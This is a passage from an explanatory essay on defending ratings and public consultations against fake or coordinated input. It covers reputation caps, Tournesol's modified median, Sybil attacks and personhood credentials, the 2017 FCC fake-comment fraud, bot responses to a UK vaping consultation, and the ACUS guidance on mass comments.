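Suppose new accounts start with a reputation of 0.01, and the system thinks a claim about waiters' pay is 60% likely to be true. A new account reports 0%, which lowers the prediction only to 59.4%. If the claim turns out to be true, the account's reputation falls by 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084, to 0.0016. An account that had reported 100% would have gained 0.0016. After about 31 correct reports like this, it would have full influence.

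An account loses reputation for each harmful report and can't go below zero, so its total damage can never exceed its starting reputation. An owner with 200 new accounts could add at most 200 × 0.01 = 2 points of squared error across all questions, where one point is the gap between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one. This limits the total damage but doesn't protect any particular question. An attacker could build up reputation by rating recipes accurately, then use all of it on harmful reports about tipping.

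The limiter also wastes information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any system with this kind of protection must discard some information from each honest rater. The limiter also works only if the outcome is eventually known, so it can't help with a question such as whether diners ought to tip.

Tournesol, a non-profit site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, limits influence without waiting for an outcome. Its researchers combine people's scores with a modified median, which chooses the group score m that minimises

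m² / (2L) + w₁|m − x₁| + … + wₙ|m − xₙ|.

Each x is one person's score, and each w is that person's voting weight. The absolute differences alone would give the ordinary median, as in the strategyproof method for learning from ratings. The first term keeps the combined score near zero until enough people support moving it, and prevents anyone from moving it by more than L times their weight.

If L is 0.01 and everyone has a weight of 1, an association with 100 members can move the score by at most one point, however extreme their ratings. The cap also limits honest groups with an urgent need, so ten wheelchair users who all need the same information can move the score by at most 0.1. A large coordinated group can still get the score it wants.

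Both caps depend on knowing how many people there are. In 2002, John Douceur showed that a system without a trusted authority to vouch for identities can't fully prevent one attacker from posing as many users. Tournesol gives more weight to people who have an email address from a trusted organisation or are vouched for by trusted users. This keeps out many fake accounts, but it disadvantages real people who have neither.

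In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a broader solution called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential, which they could use to prove they were a real person without revealing their identity. People could still sell or lend their credentials, some would struggle to obtain one, and the issuers would gain a lot of power. A credential also doesn't show why its holder gave a particular rating, so a hundred restaurant owners with valid credentials could still follow the same instructions.

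### Fake comments in Washington

Governments face the same problem when they invite the public to comment on new rules. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a policy that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

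| Source of the fake comments | Position on repeal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by a broadband industry group | For | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against | More than 1.6 million |

The industry group spent $4.2 million on its campaign. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), its contractors were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards for comments, but instead they invented comments and attached real people's names without permission. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes a woman who found a comment in the name of her mother, who had never followed policy debates. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would not have caught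 these fake comments.

The email addresses attached to the comments were more revealing. Jeremy Singer-Vine, who analysed the comments for the BuzzFeed News investigation, checked samples of the addresses against records of data breaches. In an account published by the Center for Public Integrity, he says that 94% of the addresses in one group of 1.9 million comments came from a single breach. A genuine campaign would be very unlikely to draw almost all its supporters from the victims of one breach.

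Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, kept only about 800,000 comments whose wording set them apart from form letters and fraud campaigns. Of these, 99.7% opposed the repeal. This is good evidence about people who wrote their own comments, but the filter also removed comments from real people who had signed a form letter. Excluding the comments that the attorney general's investigation found to be fake leaves more than four million, so the filter must have dropped over three million that were not found to be fake.

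### Automated responses in London

The British government had more success with a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. It received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them as the work of bots, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The rejected responses contained data that someone filling in the form by hand could not have produced. Many were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

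In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of these responses in *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the rejected responses answered exactly three questions, and that over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the government had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses it accepted supported them. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

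The strongest evidence was how the responses arrived. A real campaign could also have produced thousands of identical answers to three questions, but its supporters would normally have used the form and their own internet connections. Outsiders cannot verify this evidence because the government refused to release the technical data. Maani and Gilmore therefore could not check the classification or establish who had sent the responses.

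These cases were also easy to detect. Schneier on Security (2021) attributes the discovery of the FCC scheme to its crudeness and warns that AI can now write convincing comments in large numbers. An attacker could also vary the timing and internet addresses of the comments. Known cases make detection look more reliable than it is because they leave out the attacks that nobody detected.

### What mistakes cost real movements

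Genuine campaigns can look suspicious too. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The responses were therefore highly dependent, but we can't tell from that figure how many came from people who held the view they sent.

Australia's 2023 consultation on vaping is harder to classify. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of responses from individual vapers contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. The shared text adds little evidence about the health effects of vaping, and readers should know who wrote it. But a vaper who used the template may still have sincerely objected to losing a product they buy.

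People sometimes allege fraud just because they dislike the result. After 18,480 people responded to a European consultation on vape taxes, the historian Rutger Bregman called them "corporate sock puppets". An opinion piece in The Critic replied that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million had responded to a European consultation about changing the clocks. We should expect an honest consultation to draw high turnout among people with a lot at stake.

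A detector that is usually right can still do a lot of harm if most campaigns are genuine. Suppose 5% of mass campaigns are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fake ones and 10% of the genuine ones. Of every 1,000 campaigns, it would flag 45 fake ones and 95 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged campaigns would be genuine. Discarding each genuine campaign would also remove thousands of people who hold the same view, which could reverse the apparent balance of opinion.

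In 2021 more than 80 organisations and individuals raised this concern with the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. According to Free Press, one of the signatories, they feared that agencies would dismiss genuine mass comments as a burden or display them in a way that hid the number of participants. Other signatories included the Center for Disability Rights and the National Coalition for the Homeless, whose members may struggle to influence policy in other ways. The Center for Progressive Reform has also published an argument that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public preferences.

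The final recommendation, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), treats three kinds of comment differently:

- Mass comments, including identical ones from an organised campaign: agencies may group them and display one example, but any total they report should include every copy.
- Computer-generated comments: agencies should label them or store them separately where possible, and consider a test that checks whether the sender is human.
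- Falsely attributed comments: agencies should let people ask them to remove or anonymise comments sent in their name.

ACUS did not say how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. But its rule for mass comments would suit a chatbot developer who needs to separate questions of fact from questions of value. If 5,000 users send the same text about waiters' pay, the developer can read its evidence once and still record that 5,000 people sent it.

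Azzurra Moores, of the think tank Demos, said of the British case that every barrier to bots makes it harder for real people to take part. A developer could limit that burden by contacting a random sample of a campaign's supporters instead of checking everyone's identity. If half the names were fraudulent, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include several people who had never heard of the campaign. Some real supporters won't reply, though, so the developer shouldn't treat silence as proof of fraud.
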